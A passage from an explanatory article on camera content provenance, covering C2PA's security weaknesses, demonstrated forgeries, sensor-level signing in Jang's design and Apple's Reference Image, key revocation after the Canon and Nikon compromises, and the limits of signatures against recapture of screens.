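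C2PA does not appear to have replied to this finding. In its security guidance, C2PA describes a design that aims to prevent "unauthorized tampering" with content or manifests but does not stop someone from removing a manifest completely. The lottery picture arguably doesn't contradict that aim, because the signer himself chose what to leave out. But a newsroom that saw a valid result and a date would not know that unless it inspected the manifest in detail.

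Buchanan's demonstration used a photo and required control over the signing process. An unmodified camera app would not produce such a manifest. He is sceptical of the Pixel 10's own timestamps but has not tested them.

### The standard under formal analysis

Unlike Horshack and Buchanan, who each started with a device, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) started with the standard. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, they asked whether it would work as promised even if everyone followed it. The team came mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and included a researcher from the US National Security Agency.

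Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, a selection of verification programs and an early version of the conformance programme. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using a mathematical model to work out what each participant can be certain of when an attacker interferes. The study covers five security goals. C2PA claims the first two, and the team added the other three because it considers them essential to any such system.

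| Goal | What it requires | Claimed by C2PA? | Main reason it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Verifiers detect changes to the signed claims | Yes | Verifiers can accept a key known to be compromised |
| Weak file integrity | Verifiers detect changes outside the exclusions | Yes | Same reason |
| Timestamp agreement | Camera and verifier agree on the timestamp | No | Someone can replace the timestamp |
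| Validator consistency | Verifiers with the same version and trust lists agree | No | Loose rules let them reach different results |
| Strong file integrity | Verifiers detect changes anywhere in the file | No | Exclusions leave some bytes unprotected |

A viewer who sees a date will assume that it is the original one, even though the C2PA standard doesn't guarantee this. The standard hasn't failed by its own wording, but a viewer who relies on the date can still be misled.

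The formal analysis showed that someone can remove a timestamp and attach another, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a picture, and verifiers displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest time service stamps only the current time, so a replacement from one would be later than the original, and the file would still have existed by that date. But if someone replaced the timestamp on last year's flood video with one from this morning, the timestamp would no longer show that a caption reading "Our town this morning" was false.

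Exclusions also affect uncompromised phones. Google's Pixel 10 Pro keeps a photo's GPS location in an excluded part of the file. The researchers changed the location in one photo, and a verifier from C2PA's own conformance programme displayed the false location without detecting the change. The standard allows this exclusion so that people can remove their location before sharing a picture. The researchers suggest using additional signatures instead, which would let people remove the location without leaving it open to alteration.

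Genuine pictures can also fail verification. A picture from a pilot project run by the Arizona Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a signature that stops working after a year is of limited use for those records.

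The team also found that certification relied largely on manufacturers' reports about their own products. Nobody examined the source code or tested how the products behaved, and the programme had no security requirements for verifiers. Two certified verifiers can therefore disagree about the same picture, including about whether AI generated it. The assurance levels described earlier apply to products that create signatures, so a camera's Level 2 rating does not cover the software that later checks its pictures.

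The researchers say that C2PA, in version 2.3 of its standard, and Google, in the Pixel 10 Pro, adopted some of their suggestions, but their summary does not list which ones. They say version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. The public record therefore doesn't show which weaknesses remain in current products, except those someone has demonstrated, such as the location change on the Pixel 10 Pro.

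### How much harm can a rare forgery do?

C2PA's supporters can fairly answer some criticism, such as complaints about misleading captions, by pointing out that C2PA never promised to certify the truth of signed statements, a limit that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also stresses. That answer is weaker against Buchanan, because the false statement in his forgeries was that a camera had captured the picture, which is the main thing a camera's signature is supposed to establish.

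A more practical defence of signing is that such forgeries will be rare. Most people who post synthetic video don't want to compromise a phone, and many don't even remove a visible watermark. If signing makes forgery difficult for all but a few, it could still be worthwhile. An advertising agency checking whether a supplier used real photographs may not need anything stronger.

But the few remaining forgers are likely to concentrate on the footage that matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives a million signed clips in a year and 100 are forged. A signed clip chosen at random then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. But if 50 of the million clips could swing an election or send someone to prison, and 10 of those 50 are forged, one in five of them is false. A newsroom that relied on the overall rate would greatly underestimate the risk that such a clip is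 false.

A trusted badge could make each of these forgeries more damaging by convincing people who would otherwise be suspicious. Krawetz warned in his talk that regular users "will blindly trust C2PA". His prediction is plausible, but Horshack and Buchanan used their forgeries to test only devices and verification software, not viewers' reactions.

Forgeries may not stay rare. One compromised phone can sign any number of files, so a single skilled person could supply forgeries to many other people. Because the Pixel uses each signing key only once, a newsroom that exposed one forgery couldn't use its signature to find the rest.

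The defence based on rarity therefore works for routine material and fails for contested footage. Golaszewski and colleagues similarly call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. A newsroom can still use signatures, because a valid one rules out the many forgers who can write a prompt but can't compromise a camera. If the clip shows a flooded street, the editor can then look for a second recording, made by someone on the other side of the street.

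## Does it help to sign inside the image sensor?

Signing inside the sensor would have stopped the false pictures that Horshack and Buchanan made, because it leaves no gap between the sensor and the signing key for false data to enter. The most fully described system of this kind, Apple's Reference Image, works only for still photos so far. It also requires viewers to trust Apple's servers instead of the software on the phone.

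### An unguarded link

In most phones and cameras, the sensor and the processor are separate chips. The sensor sends its readings across a short connection inside the device, usually in a format called CSI-2. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that the standard version of this connection neither encrypts nor authenticates the data. The processor accepts any stream in the right format because it can't check whether its own sensor sent it.

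This makes an injection attack possible, in which someone feeds a device false video that it treats as its camera's output. The phone's software would then process and sign the video as usual. Buchanan had to take over the operating system, but this attack could leave it unchanged, so attestation would find nothing wrong. Jang calls the attack practical because suitable hardware is sold openly, but doesn't report using the attack to forge a clip on a phone that signs its footage.

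Jang's remedy protects the link in four ways:

- The sensor and processor prove their identities to each other before any pictures pass between them.
- The sensor encrypts everything it sends.
- It adds a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key, to each packet or frame. The processor recomputes the tag, and if even one bit has changed, the two don't match.
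- It numbers the frames, so nobody can record a genuine frame and send it again later.

The data then goes to a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that hardware isolates from the operating system. Software there checks the tags, converts the readings into a picture, and signs a C2PA manifest.

Much of this already exists for cars, whose computers must be able to rely on their cameras. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, released a similar set of protections in 2024, but they end at the processor. A newsroom couldn't check the tags, because that takes a secret key that only the sensor and processor share. Jang's main addition is a signature that outsiders can check.

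Jang built only a small part of the design. The prototype consisted of an ordinary camera module, a programmable chip that computed the tags, and a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) that received the pictures. The Pi's receiver couldn't handle the kind of packet meant for the tags, so Jang had to send the tags as if they were image data.

Speed was a bigger problem. The chip needed about 10 million clock cycles to compute the tag for one frame of 1920×1232 pixels. Video at 30 frames a second would therefore take about 300 million cycles a second, which is faster than Jang's module could run on that chip. Jang concluded that real-time video needs circuits designed for cryptography.

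Signing in a trusted execution environment and support for commercial phones are planned but not finished. The prototype also left the first part of the link unprotected because an off-the-shelf sensor can't authenticate its own data, so protecting that part requires a different sensor.

### Apple's digital negative

Apple had such a sensor made for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which it announced on 9 September 2026. Apple (2026) described the new camera mode in a design post six days later. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, and Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, give further details. A photo goes through these steps:

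1. On the factory line, each sensor generates its own private key and never releases it. Apple certifies the matching public key and records which sensor belongs with which Secure Enclave, the secure hardware in the phone's main processor.
2. When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state. Its internal software can no longer alter the pixel data.
3. The sensor signs the raw pixels immediately after capture, together with a token that shows the earliest time at which the photo could have been taken.
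4. The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom.
5. The phone requests a second token, which gives the latest possible time.
6. The phone stores all this as a "digital negative" next to the ordinary photo, which the owner can still edit.
7. If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers for processing private data. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave came from the same phone. A neural network also scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of real sensor data.
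8. The servers turn the negative into a viewable JPEG, and Apple's signing service signs it. All reference images carry the same Apple signature.

The two tokens work because nobody can have a token before the time service issues it. If a phone receives one at 8:00, photographs the flooded street at 8:07 and gets the next at 8:15, the photo must date from between 8:00 and 8:15. Phones fetch a new token every 15 minutes on average, and losing the connection widens the window. Rechsteiner says that if the servers can't verify the first token, they use 31 March 2026 as the earliest date, because the feature didn't exist before then.

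A C2PA timestamp gives only the latest date a photo could have been taken, and Golaszewski and colleagues were able to replace one timestamp with another. In Apple's design, the sensor signs the first token along with the pixels, so replacing the second token on a photo of last year's flood would only widen the range of possible capture dates to run from last year to today. It would not make the photo look as if it had been taken this morning.

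The reference image isn't used to make a comparable claim about where the photo was taken. Gregory notes that verification doesn't rely on location data, which can be inaccurate and can endanger the photographer.

After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it. A newsroom with a contested photo should ask for the negative early, because nobody can examine the raw data once it is erased, but handing it over carries a privacy risk. A photo shared before development may reveal the phone's serial number and parts of the scene outside the zoomed frame, according to an Apple support page that a reader quoted in the comments on *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026).

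### Which forgeries it should stop

Horshack's composite would fail because Apple's sensor signs only its own readings, before any blending. An attacker with Buchanan's control of the operating system could still alter the pixels, but they would no longer match the sensor's signature, and Apple's servers should refuse to develop them. False data fed into the link would fail the same check.

A phone's owner also couldn't exclude the picture from the hash, as Buchanan did with the lottery ticket, because the phone doesn't write the final signature.

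| Attack | Jang's design | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| A camera feature adds a picture from elsewhere | Stops it if the isolated software allows no such feature | Stops it |
| An attacker controls the operating system | Stops it while the isolated area remains secure | Stops it |
| Someone feeds false data into the sensor link | Stops it | Stops it |
| A dishonest signer excludes the picture from the hash | Stops it while the isolated area remains secure | Stops it |
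| Someone extracts a sensor's private key | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it, but Apple can revoke the sensor's photos |
| Someone photographs a screen | Doesn't stop it | Unclear |

The table describes how the designs should behave. No independent researcher appears to have published a test of Reference Image by early December 2026, and Jang's full design doesn't exist yet. Buchanan's forgeries are a reason for caution, since Google's system also looked strong in theory, although Apple's design doesn't rely on the assumption he exploited.

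The last row is uncertain because Apple keeps the neural network's workings private. Gregory writes that Apple's design post doesn't specify whether the network checks for photos of screens, which specialist capture apps have done for some time. Developers raised the same problem in online discussions of the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

### What viewers have to trust Apple with

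In *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026), the software developer Michael Tsai wrote that he didn't understand why the feature required an upload to a server. The upload is needed because a signature on raw readings doesn't cover the picture made from them. If the phone made the picture, an attacker who controlled the phone could change it, so Apple moved that work to computers that the phone's owner can't tamper with.

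Apple designs the system, certifies the sensor keys, issues the time tokens, runs the servers and signs the finished picture. One of Schneier's readers said that Apple will now vouch for the image in place of the photographer. Google has similar roles in the Pixel system, but in Apple's system a false reference image would require a failure in the sensor or in Apple's services, not just a compromised phone.

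Outsiders can check some of this. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that experts can examine the software that develops the negatives. Rechsteiner adds that Apple records every production version of Private Cloud Compute in a tamper-evident public log, so it couldn't switch to different software for certain photos without leaving evidence. An outside auditor also examined Apple's controls over the system that provisions these servers. However, the audit report that Apple (2026) released covers May 2025 to April 2026, before Reference Image launched, and it isn't a test of the camera.

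The neural network is harder to assess. It looks for raw data that didn't come from a genuine Apple sensor, so a false positive would be a real photo that it scores as suspicious. Gregory considers keeping the model secret defensible because publishing it would help people defeat it. He also explains that Apple keeps a running score for each sensor and can revoke all of a sensor's photos if they drift too far from what the hardware should produce. Sensor noise such as PRNU varies between sensors, and hardware can age or get damaged. A photographer would therefore want to know how often the model makes mistakes, but an outsider can't inspect the model to find out.

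Apple's requirement that processing be "publicly verifiable" covers processing that changes the image. The score doesn't change the image, so keeping the model private doesn't strictly break the requirement. But a photographer whose genuine picture scored badly would have little basis for an appeal.

Privacy also depends partly on Apple. Outsiders can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, and the servers are designed to keep even Apple from seeing the pictures. But Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took each photo, because it needs one for revocation, and that record links a journalist's pictures to one another.

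### How specialists judge it

Gregory has worked on trusted cameras for more than a decade with WITNESS, a human rights organisation. He calls Apple's method of capture "the most reliable yet seen for ensuring a photo shows reality". He particularly values that photographers don't have to identify themselves and that Apple has planned for failures. Apple briefed him before the launch, and he helped develop C2PA's guiding principles, so he knows both approaches well. But his praise is for the design, and even a perfect sensor signature can't rule out a staged scene.

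The security writer Bruce Schneier published a short, favourable note on the system in October. He called the details interesting but did not report testing it. He also wrote that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. One of his readers pointed out that Apple's design post contradicts this.

Apple's comparison with its competitors is partly unfair. Apple argues that systems based on C2PA can expose photographers by tying a picture to a particular device or person. That is a reasonable concern about some cameras, but not about the Pixel 10, which uses single-use certificates. Apple also criticises earlier systems for relying on the operating system's clock, but the Pixel 10 has its own secure clock. The sensor signature is the more important difference.

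Another of Schneier's readers asked why Apple couldn't do all this with C2PA. Jang's design protects the sensor link and still produces a standard C2PA file, which suggests that Apple could have combined the two. Apple instead made a format that people can view only on its latest operating systems, although MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reported that other companies' apps on those systems will be able to display the images. The need for an Apple operating system is a serious limitation for a newsroom whose staff use Windows or Android.

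### Detail the sensor never recorded

Signing in the sensor also helps when there is no attacker, because modern cameras change their pictures so much that a genuine signature can cover detail that was never in the sensor's data. Apple explained in a talk for developers that a fully processed iPhone photo combines several frames and that the phone's software then improves the fine detail. A camera that signs at the end of this process certifies the improved version. The "Computational Capture" label doesn't show viewers what the software changed.

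Every camera has to estimate part of the picture. Each pixel on a typical colour sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The camera then estimates the other two, a step called demosaicing. A finished picture of 48 million pixels therefore contains 48 million measured colour values and 96 million estimated ones.

The simplest method averages the values of neighbouring pixels. If a red pixel lies between green pixels with values of 100 and 110, the software gives it a green value of 105. This can blur an edge, but the rule is fixed, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

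A neural network bases its estimates on patterns in its training pictures. The results often look better. Digital Camera World's *iPhone photos are about to get a lot less noisy* reported that Apple's new raw photo engine uses machine learning in demosaicing, which greatly reduces grain and false colours. The danger is greatest where the sensor recorded very little. If a street sign in the flood picture is only a few pixels high, the readings might fit both "Mill Road" and "Hill Road". A network that had learned what lettering looks like could produce either name in crisp letters, and an editor might use it to identify the street.

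Apple's answer is to process the picture as little as possible and let outsiders inspect the processing. The servers demosaic the picture, adjust its brightness and contrast, and compress it. Rechsteiner expects the results to look less brilliant than ordinary iPhone photos, which is acceptable for evidence. But inspection is most useful when the processing follows fixed rules. If developers added a neural network, experts could see that it was there but would find it much harder to predict how it would render a particular sign.

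The negative gives investigators an original to check. Gregory compares this to the old practice of looking at the film when someone doubted a print. An examiner who still had the negative could see that the sign covered too few pixels for anyone to read.

### Why video is harder

Reference Image had no video version as of early December 2026, as far as public announcements show. Apple's design post discusses only photographs, and its *iPhone User Guide* lists the feature among its photo topics but lists no equivalent for video.

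Raw video would produce far more data than a photo. The rate is:

width × height × bits per pixel × frames per second

Raw 4K video at 30 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel, a common depth for raw files, produces 3840 × 2160 × 12 × 30, or about 3 billion bits (373 megabytes) a second. At that rate, it would fill the smallest iPhone 18 Pro's 256 gigabytes of storage in about 11 minutes, even if the phone were empty.

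The table shows the same calculation for Jang's test frame and for the full 48 megapixels of the iPhone's main camera. The last column scales up the speed Jang's prototype would have needed, assuming the work grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

| Frame, at 30 frames a second | Raw data per second | Ten-second clip | Clock speed Jang's module would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1232 | 106 MB | 1.1 GB | 300 MHz |
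| 3840×2160 (4K) | 373 MB | 3.7 GB | about 1,050 MHz |
| 48 megapixels | 2,160 MB | 21.6 GB | about 6,100 MHz |

The seemingly prohibitive speeds in the last column reflect one experimental module. AES, the cipher Jang used for the tags, works on blocks of 128 bits. A dedicated circuit that finished one block per cycle would need only about 23 million cycles a second for 4K video. The signatures would take little space if the camera signed lists of frame hashes, as in ONVIF's design.

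Storage and uploading are harder to handle. At 20 megabits a second, uploading a single 48-megapixel negative would take about 29 seconds, while ten seconds of raw 4K video would take about 25 minutes. Apple's servers would then have to develop the video's 300 frames instead of one picture. Lossless compression would shrink the files without breaking the signature, since software can restore the original readings exactly, but they would still be much larger than ordinary video.

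Video also needs protections that a photo doesn't. The signed data would have to establish the order of the frames, for instance with the numbers in Jang's design. An image sensor also records no sound, so if a witness is speaking in the clip, the camera would need another way to authenticate the microphone's data.

The phone can't save space by keeping the sensor's signature and throwing away the raw frames, because the signature wouldn't match the compressed video. In Jang's approach, the isolated part of the processor checks the sensor's data as it arrives, compresses the video and signs the result, so the phone doesn't have to store the raw frames or make a large upload. But viewers would again have to trust the phone's processor, and if an attacker broke into that isolated part, there would be no raw frames to compare with the forged video.

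## What happens when a camera or its key can no longer be trusted?

Canon and Nikon sold cameras that signed photos years before C2PA existed. ElcomSoft, a security company in Moscow, broke both systems, and neither manufacturer had an easy way to recover.

### The keys inside Canon and Nikon cameras

Canon's Original Data Security system was meant to show that nobody had altered a photo or the location stored with it, and the Associated Press used it. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) announced that the company had extracted secret keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures. Canon's own checking kit accepted these pictures as originals. One shows an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the Moon, according to Computerworld.

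Canon's design used a message authentication code, which uses the same secret to create and check a tag. In the second version of the system, every camera of a given model had the same 256-bit secret, so anyone who extracted it from one camera could forge photos from any camera of that model. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) listed ten models whose keys ElcomSoft researcher Dmitry Sklyarov had obtained, and reported that he had also broken a third version of the system.

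Five months later, ElcomSoft (2011) announced that it had extracted a signing key from a Nikon camera and said the weakness affected nine models. Nikon used public-key signatures, so its checking software didn't need to contain a secret. But the private key was still inside the camera, and Nikon hadn't protected it well enough.

ElcomSoft had an interest in publicity, and Imaging Resource said at the time that it had not verified the company's claims. But ElcomSoft published its forged pictures, so anyone with the manufacturers' checking software could test them.

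ElcomSoft called Canon's problem a design flaw that nobody could fix. If Canon had withdrawn a shared key, every genuine photo from that model would have lost its proof, but as long as the key stayed valid, nobody could have told those photos from forgeries. Better-protected keys in new cameras would not have helped existing pictures. ElcomSoft's chief executive, Vladimir Katalov, also asked how anyone could know that others hadn't been forging photos this way for years.

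### What the forger controls

Extracting a key is only one way to get false signatures. C2PA treats a stolen key, a misused signing device and a certificate issued to the wrong person as separate threats, and each gives a forger different powers.

A forger with a stolen key can sign any file on any computer and give copies of the key to others, so taking away the camera doesn't stop the forgeries. But the forger can only pose as the key's original holder, so a key from a Sony camera can't produce a Nikon signature.

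A forger who can only make a device sign on command, as Horshack and Buchanan did, needs access to that device for every forgery. The forger loses this ability if an update closes the flaw or the issuer refuses to provide more certificates. C2PA also warns that a forger may try to add statements that the camera was not designed to make. If a camera signed a false statement about the photographer's identity, for example, viewers might assume that the manufacturer had checked it.

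A dishonest issuer can do the most damage because it can certify keys for cameras that never existed. An honest issuer could do the same if a government ordered it to or a forger deceived it. C2PA (2025) opens its trust list to any organisation that issues certificates and meets its policy. This prevents a few companies from controlling the system, but verifiers must then trust every issuer on the list.

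C2PA can remove a bad certificate issuer, but doing so invalidates every manifest that depends on it. Google issues the certificates for Pixel phones, so removing it would invalidate the proof attached to every honest Pixel owner's pictures.

An independent time service limits all these forgers because it won't backdate a timestamp. The protection is weaker if one company both certifies cameras and runs the time service, because someone who controlled that company could falsify both certificates and timestamps.

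### Which old signatures can still count

An issuer revokes a certificate by declaring that verifiers should stop accepting it. Timestamps let verifiers reject later signatures without discarding everything the camera ever signed.

Suppose someone steals a camera's key on 10 March, and the issuer finds out and revokes the certificate on 20 March. The issuer can make the revocation take effect from either date. The table applies to verifiers that check for revocation and reject signatures from a revoked key unless a trusted timestamp shows they were made before the date the issuer chose.

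| Clip | Trusted timestamp | Revoked from 20 March | Revoked from 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, recorded in February | February | Accepted | Accepted |
| Genuine, recorded in February | None | Rejected | Rejected |
| Genuine, recorded on 15 March | 15 March | Accepted | Rejected |
| Forged on 15 March | 15 March | Accepted | Rejected |
| Forged in April, with a false February date from the camera | None | Rejected | Rejected |

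The genuine and forged clips from 15 March get the same result because a verifier has the same evidence for both. The issuer has to choose between accepting some forgeries and rejecting some genuine footage. If it doesn't know when the theft happened, the cautious choice is to backdate the revocation to the earliest possible date. Nikon's 2025 flaw was present from the day the signing feature launched, so no timestamp could separate a safe period from an unsafe one.

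According to C2PA, an issuer can make a revocation apply to only some of a key's signatures, depending on their timestamps. When it signs, the camera can also obtain a statement that its certificate is still good. The Content Authenticity Initiative presents timestamps as a way to avoid checking revocation with an online service each time someone views a file.

This is convenient and works well for certificates that have merely expired, but it works badly when the issuer discovers a theft late. The stolen certificate was still valid on 15 March, so a verifier that checks only whether it was valid at the time of signing will accept the forgery indefinitely.

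### One compromised camera in a million

The number of keys also affects how much genuine footage can no longer be verified after a revocation. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million cameras, each of which has signed 1,000 genuine clips, and one camera turns out to be compromised. The numbers are invented, and the table doesn't account for timestamps.

| How the manufacturer assigns keys | Genuine clips that lose their proof | Who can link clips from one camera |
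|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole model | 1 billion | Nobody, from the key alone |
| One key per camera | 1,000 | Anyone |
| One key per clip, with a record of each camera's keys | 1,000 | Whoever holds the record |
| One key per clip, with no record | None if the issuer revokes only known forgeries, 1 billion if it revokes every key | Nobody, from the keys alone |

Timestamps reduce these losses. If 900 of each camera's 1,000 clips had trusted timestamps from before the compromise, a model-wide revocation would invalidate the signatures on 100 million clips instead of a billion, and revoking one camera's key would invalidate 100 instead of 1,000.

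Giving each camera its own key, which seems an obvious improvement on Canon's design, lets anyone link the owner's anonymous files to their named ones. Google's single-use keys avoid this risk. Linking could endanger a journalist, but a police force that owns its cameras may want its files linked.

Signing each clip with a different key protects the journalist but complicates revocation. If the issuer keeps no record of which keys went to which camera, it can revoke the certificate used for an exposed forgery but can't find the camera's other certificates. Keeping a record lets the issuer revoke them all, but the record also shows which files came from the same owner.

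### Whether anyone noticed Nikon's revocation

In September 2025, Nikon took the drastic option and told customers by email that it would invalidate every signing certificate it had issued, honest photographers' as well as Horshack's. It also told them that the credentials on their existing photos could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

Even then, a Z6III that already held a certificate could keep signing images as long as its owner never connected it to Nikon's cloud service, as PetaPixel reported, and a forger would have had no reason to connect it.

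The larger problem was that the available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default, although C2PA's software included such a check. Horshack's forgeries failed verification when he forced the check, and he asked the developers of one open-source tool to make it automatic. heise online's *Photo news* reported that Nikon had switched off its own verification service for all its cameras, while other sites continued to accept the false pictures.

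Many months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked one of Horshack's AI-generated pictures with two verifiers that C2PA had certified. Adobe's verifier marked the signature valid and the other marked it invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025 and Nikon announced it in September, but verifiers had months to act on it in either case.

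Golaszewski and colleagues trace the failure to the standard, which makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. C2PA allows only one method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a verifier queries a server about a particular certificate. The server may then learn that someone is looking at a file signed with that certificate. If the camera uses each certificate only once, the query identifies the exact photo.

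The alternative is a certificate revocation list, which a verifier downloads and searches on its own computer. The issuer learns that someone has fetched the list but not which file they are checking. C2PA forbids such lists, and Golaszewski and colleagues consider this a mistake because lists offer much better privacy. They want C2PA to require revocation checks, using a method that protects the viewer's privacy.

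Revocation lists get much longer when every photo has its own certificate. Revoking a camera with one key adds a single entry, while revoking one with 1,000 single-use certificates adds 1,000. If 10,000 such cameras were compromised, the list would grow by ten million entries. A newsroom could manage that much data, but a phone would need a compact way to store it.

### Apple's private record

Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took each reference image, so it can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, while outsiders still can't link two pictures. Before the launch, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* reported that Apple can also refuse to authenticate further photos from a suspect sensor.

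Each finished image has its own identifier. In a passage Schneier quotes, Apple says viewers' devices use a locally stored list to check whether a photo has been revoked, so Apple doesn't learn which photo someone is viewing. This avoids the privacy problem that led C2PA to make revocation checks optional.

In the example of the million cameras, Apple uses the third arrangement in the table, but with identifiers instead of single-use keys. If a sensor is compromised, only its owner's photos can no longer be trusted. The photographer's anonymity depends on Apple keeping the record secret, and developers who discussed the launch objected to this dependence on Apple's cloud, according to InfoQ.

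Photographers can also give up their anonymity by accident. A photo shared before development may carry hardware identifiers, as 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* also noted, so someone who received two such files could tell that they came from the same phone.

Revocation can be abused to discredit genuine evidence. One reader of Schneier's blog asked what would stop someone from compromising a journalist's phone so that Apple would invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple could limit the damage by revoking only the forged photos, but it would first have to work out which ones they were. A government might also pressure an issuer to revoke a genuine picture's authentication. Viewers could easily mistake the loss of authentication for proof that the picture is fake.

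### Flaws that no update can repair

A manufacturer can normally repair a compromised camera's software and issue a new certificate, but some hardware flaws rule this out. Many chips start by running a small program that the factory has stored permanently so that an attacker can't replace it, which also means the manufacturer can't correct a mistake in it. If the factory also fixed a secret key into the chip, no update can make that key secret again after someone has read it.

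Giving each camera its own key doesn't help much when the flaw is in the design. If a million cameras contain the same faulty chip, a forger can buy any of them and compromise it. A verifier can't tell which owners have compromised their cameras, so the manufacturer faces the same choice as if all million shared one key.

The manufacturer can stop issuing certificates to the affected model. Google could do this with Pixels if Buchanan is right that their hardware problem has no realistic fix. Honest owners of a model cut off this way have to buy another camera if they want to sign footage. Their older recordings may remain credible if independent timestamps show they were made before the flaw became public. But Katalov's question still applies, because somebody may have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet.

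### Proofs that have to last for decades

Besides the 22-month rule for federal election records, US law requires certain political advertising records to be kept for two years and some financial records for 25 months, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. Footage of a killing may matter for the rest of a suspect's life, and an archive may want to keep it permanently. A signature has to withstand both today's attacks and any invented while the record is still needed.

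Nikon's old image authentication system would have needed replacing even if ElcomSoft had never extracted its key. According to Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, it used RSA with 1,024-bit keys and the SHA-1 hash function. Both are now too weak for new signatures.

Version 2.2 of the C2PA standard permits RSA-PSS, a form of RSA, and two elliptic-curve schemes, ECDSA and Ed25519. At the key lengths in use, no publicly known attack using ordinary computers threatens them, but a sufficiently large quantum computer would break all three. C2PA's security guidance explicitly excludes quantum attacks, which is reasonable for pictures that need to be trusted only for a short time but not for those kept in an archive.

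The final signature on Apple's reference images instead combines RSA, with a 3,072-bit key, and ML-DSA-87, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). Such combinations are usually meant to make a forger break both schemes. ML-DSA is a US government standard, and its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

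ML-DSA is much newer than RSA, and nobody has proved that the lattice problems it relies on are hard, so someone may find a faster way to solve them. That makes it difficult to be confident that Apple's signatures will stay secure for several decades.

The RSA half would protect them if someone found a way to break ML-DSA with an ordinary computer. An attacker with a large quantum computer could probably break RSA, so against that attacker the proof depends on ML-DSA alone.

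C2PA also has a reason to adopt a quantum-resistant scheme. In a 2024 draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the US standards agency NIST proposed disallowing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. That ban would cover every signature scheme that version 2.2 of C2PA's standard permits.

New cameras can adopt a stronger signature scheme, but that won't protect footage already in an archive. If someone learns to break RSA in 2045, they could forge a signature from a 2026 camera that used RSA, and a 2026 timestamp if the time service used it too. A verifier couldn't tell the forgery from a genuine 2026 clip.

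An archive can prepare for this by adding a new timestamp with a stronger scheme while the old one is still secure. A timestamp added in 2035 would show that the clip, its original signature and its first timestamp all existed ten years before anyone could forge them. The archive should also save the certificates and a record of their revocation status, because the server that provided that status for a 2026 camera may no longer be running.

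## What if a signing camera films a screen?

A camera will sign a recording of a television even if its key has never leaked and nobody has altered its software. Filming a screen or print with a real camera is called recapture, and it produces a genuine recording of a false picture. Suppose the flooded street exists only in a generated clip, and someone films that clip as it plays on a large television. The sensor measures the light that reaches it, the hash matches the video, and the secure hardware and the time service work as designed. Everything in the manifest can be true, but a viewer who assumes that the light came from a street will be wrong.

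### A limit that no signature removes

A pixel records how much light hits it, but not what the light came from. If a display and a street sent exactly the same light through the lens, the sensor would produce the same numbers, and no calculation on those numbers could tell the two apart. Real displays don't reproduce a scene that exactly, so a detector may find differences in the picture or in data from the camera's other sensors, but a signature adds nothing to that evidence. Using a longer key or having the sensor sign its own readings protects the numbers only after the sensor has measured them.

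Moving the protection into the lens doesn't help either. *NOWA* (2025) describes optics that leave an invisible fingerprint in each picture as the light passes through. The researchers tested a prototype on scenes displayed on an LCD monitor 50 centimetres away, and argued that the optics would behave the same way with real scenes. That was a reasonable shortcut for their purpose, but it also means that a picture of a monitor gets a fingerprint just as a picture of a real scene does.

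### What YouTube, Sony and Apple acknowledge

YouTube calls this problem "air-gapping". On the help page for its "Captured with a camera" label, YouTube accepts "some risk" that someone could photograph a screen showing synthetic content. Such content isn't eligible for the label, but YouTube applies the label when it detects the right metadata, and a camera pointed at a screen can produce that metadata. Enforcing the rule therefore depends on the camera detecting the screen. YouTube expects manufacturers to keep developing ways to detect screens and warns that these may vary in sophistication in the near term.

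Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* says that a digital signature alone can't distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor. Sony therefore records depth along with the picture, for video as well as photos. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* links this to Focus Map, a feature that shows videographers which parts of a scene are in focus. A television or print should appear as one flat surface, whatever the picture on it shows.

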